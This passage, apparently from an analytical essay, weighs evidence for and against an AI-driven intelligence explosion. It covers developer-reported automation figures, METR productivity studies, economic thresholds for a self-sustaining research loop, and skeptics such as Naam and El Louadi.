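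If AI research works even partly like this, a million automated researchers on a fixed set of chips would produce many good ideas that they could not yet use. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their computers were growing. If the growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

### Practice in the real world

A recent version of Benthall's point about data is meant to apply even if AI fully automates AI research. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. It adds that learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples, and that simulations don't solve the problem either, in part because automated researchers can't judge success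 at a task they don't yet understand.

The usual counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky cited it against Chollet, who had stressed how much people learn from their culture. The program needed no human games, but it needed the rules of Go, which determine exactly who has won. A program can similarly check a mathematical proof or time software, but it can't so easily find out whether a business plan was sound or whether a patient will be healthier in five years.

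The objection therefore counts much less against a machine that excels at designing AI than against one that excels at everything, because much of the work of designing AI has a measurable result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the two separately. AI could improve faster and faster at writing efficient training software, in a self-sustaining loop, while abilities that depend on outside data improved slowly. A very capable AI researcher might still invent a way to learn new jobs from very little practice, which would extend the gains to other fields.

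If practice is unavoidable, AI has to get it by working alongside people, only as fast as businesses adopt the technology. Adoption has been slow so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A Princeton computer scientist argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He nevertheless takes recursive self-improvement seriously, and says his view of AI as an ordinary technology holds only until something like that happens.

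Companies also need permission to build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An intelligence explosion would have to wait for new buildings only if it needed more chips than already exist.

### What developers report about themselves

Until 2025, these arguments were about a feedback loop that barely existed, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Developers have since begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI systems and benefit if investors think the systems are capable.

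| Company | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive |
| Anthropic | Claude "led" 26 per cent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent in March |
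| OpenAI | Its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take staff days |
| OpenAI | The share of research computing spent on running AI programmers rose a hundredfold in six months |

These figures show that the use of AI in research has grown very quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of its effect on the pace of research. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI instantly does 80 per cent of that work. The researcher saves 40 per cent of their time and gets about 1.7 times as much done. If the experiments then take as long as before, the gain is even smaller.

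Staff may also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown result is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below Anthropic's figure.

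The 26 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led. People also still supervised the general direction of the work that Claude "led".

Tests of research ability have had mixed results. Anthropic reported that when Claude and its researchers disagreed about what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. Recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to make a program run better, but they often fail at complicated debugging. In Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 produced research that failed to satisfy the original authors, and a second run of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. The agents had managed all the engineering, so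 engineering was probably no longer the main difficulty.

### Naam on OpenAI's real tasks

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop is weak, citing data OpenAI had released on how its agents performed on real tasks inside the company. OpenAI reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam read the data as showing little improvement on real research, while scores on standard tests rose quickly.

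In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he added newer figures from OpenAI and some from Google. He found that the length of real task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time increased far more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would predict from METR's time horizons, and that the gap was growing. He blames the tests, which contain mostly tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

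Real tasks are better evidence of how useful AI is to a researcher than test questions are, but the results are harder to compare over time because staff choose which tasks to hand over. As the agents improve, people are likely to give them messier work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay level despite the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this. Naam himself expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

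### Whether progress has sped up

A strong feedback loop should eventually show up as faster progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

That finding may already be out of date. METR later published a report based on data from inside Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace might now be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

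METR's report is more independent than a company's account of itself, but outsiders can't check it because its data are not public and it measures ability on Anthropic's own index instead of Epoch's public one, which has risen steadily since 2024. The 80 per cent figure is a guess. Even if training compute is ruled out, other causes remain possible, such as more researchers or more experiments.

The report still changed some minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now expects very rapid progress very soon. Zvi thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying. He puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

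A confirmed doubling would mean that a year's progress now takes six months, but that would not be an intelligence explosion. Better microscopes and faster computers have also sped up research without each gain leading to a larger one.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. METR (2026) notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, for growth that is faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no people. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately includes cases in which people still do almost all the work, and recursive self-improvement in that sense has plainly begun. Woodhouse thinks a doubled pace of AI progress would also largely meet Anthropic's definition. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, neither definition requires the feedback loop to sustain itself.

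### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests whether AI meets the paper's threshold for a self-sustaining loop, which is a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff are right that they are now four times as productive, the gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold increase.

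Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If AI had only doubled productivity over the same 16 points, the gain would be 4.4 per cent per point, and if it had raised productivity 1.4-fold, the gain would be 2.1 per cent. The loop would then have to be three to seven times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimates five to ten times, which is not far from the Cunningham group's range if one trusts the surveys that found lower productivity gains.

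These are averages over a period in which AI went from being little use to writing most of the code. The most recent points on the index may have been worth much more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is increasing, so they conclude that the loop does not sustain itself yet but might before long. In METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose". They add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

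An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI becomes very good at improving only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would fall only by half. AI is likely to start by improving the parts of its own training that are easiest to test. Some of these have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Rapid progress from such improvements would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until they ran out.

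The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from mathematics, where in three years AI went from failing at simple sums to a claimed solution of a famous open problem. He expects similar progress in AI research, because it also rewards persistence and trying enormous numbers of ideas. The comparison is weakest where computing power matters, because testing a new way of training large models is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof.

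Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion more seriously than any of these economists. They warn that years of progress might happen in months or less, and cite the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI as signs of how fast automation is advancing. Several of the group work at those companies, though they signed in a personal capacity. But InfoCom reports that they also name limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as factors that could slow or prevent an explosion. Their case requires only a reasonable chance that the loop will become self-sustaining, which the measurements don't rule out. They want governments to require companies to report how much research they have automated, how fast they are progressing and how they divide their research spending, which are largely the figures that Cunningham's group lacked.

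### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues that the record already counts heavily against Good. He writes that sixty years of effort have produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. According to him, no system has improved itself in a sustained and independent way, and people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

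He is right that nobody had observed an explosion in those sixty years, but Good predicted one only once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, and no such machine existed. For most of the period, no program could do any useful part of an AI researcher's job. The record counts against Good's dates and against anyone who expected much weaker machines to start the process, but it hardly tests his inference that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to an explosion.

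El Louadi also offers two charts, one of which shows progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sudden upward turn. He calculated the line from the growth in training computing power and a known rule for how much extra computing power reduces errors, not from measured results. This calculation leaves out software improvements, so the line could not have shown AI speeding up its own development even if that had been happening.

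The other chart compares spending on research and development, which he says rose from $52 billion to $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. By then the best models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so they could gain at most about ten more points. On tests where models had more room to improve, progress sped up in 2024.

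His better argument is that the cost of each improvement should fall once AI takes over its own development, whereas companies have had to spend more and more. Garicano and Imas's figures also show this rise in spending. The rise is to be expected while people still do most of the research, but it would seriously weaken the case for an intelligence explosion if it continued after AI had taken over.

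When El Louadi described recursive self-improvement as "unobserved", AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time was among the few public examples of AI improving AI. Evidence from 2026 has made that description too strong for the broad meaning of the term, but it is still accurate for a self-sustaining loop. The clearest sign of such a loop would be a developer whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and stock of chips stayed the same. No company has tried this, since all of them are adding to both as fast as they can.
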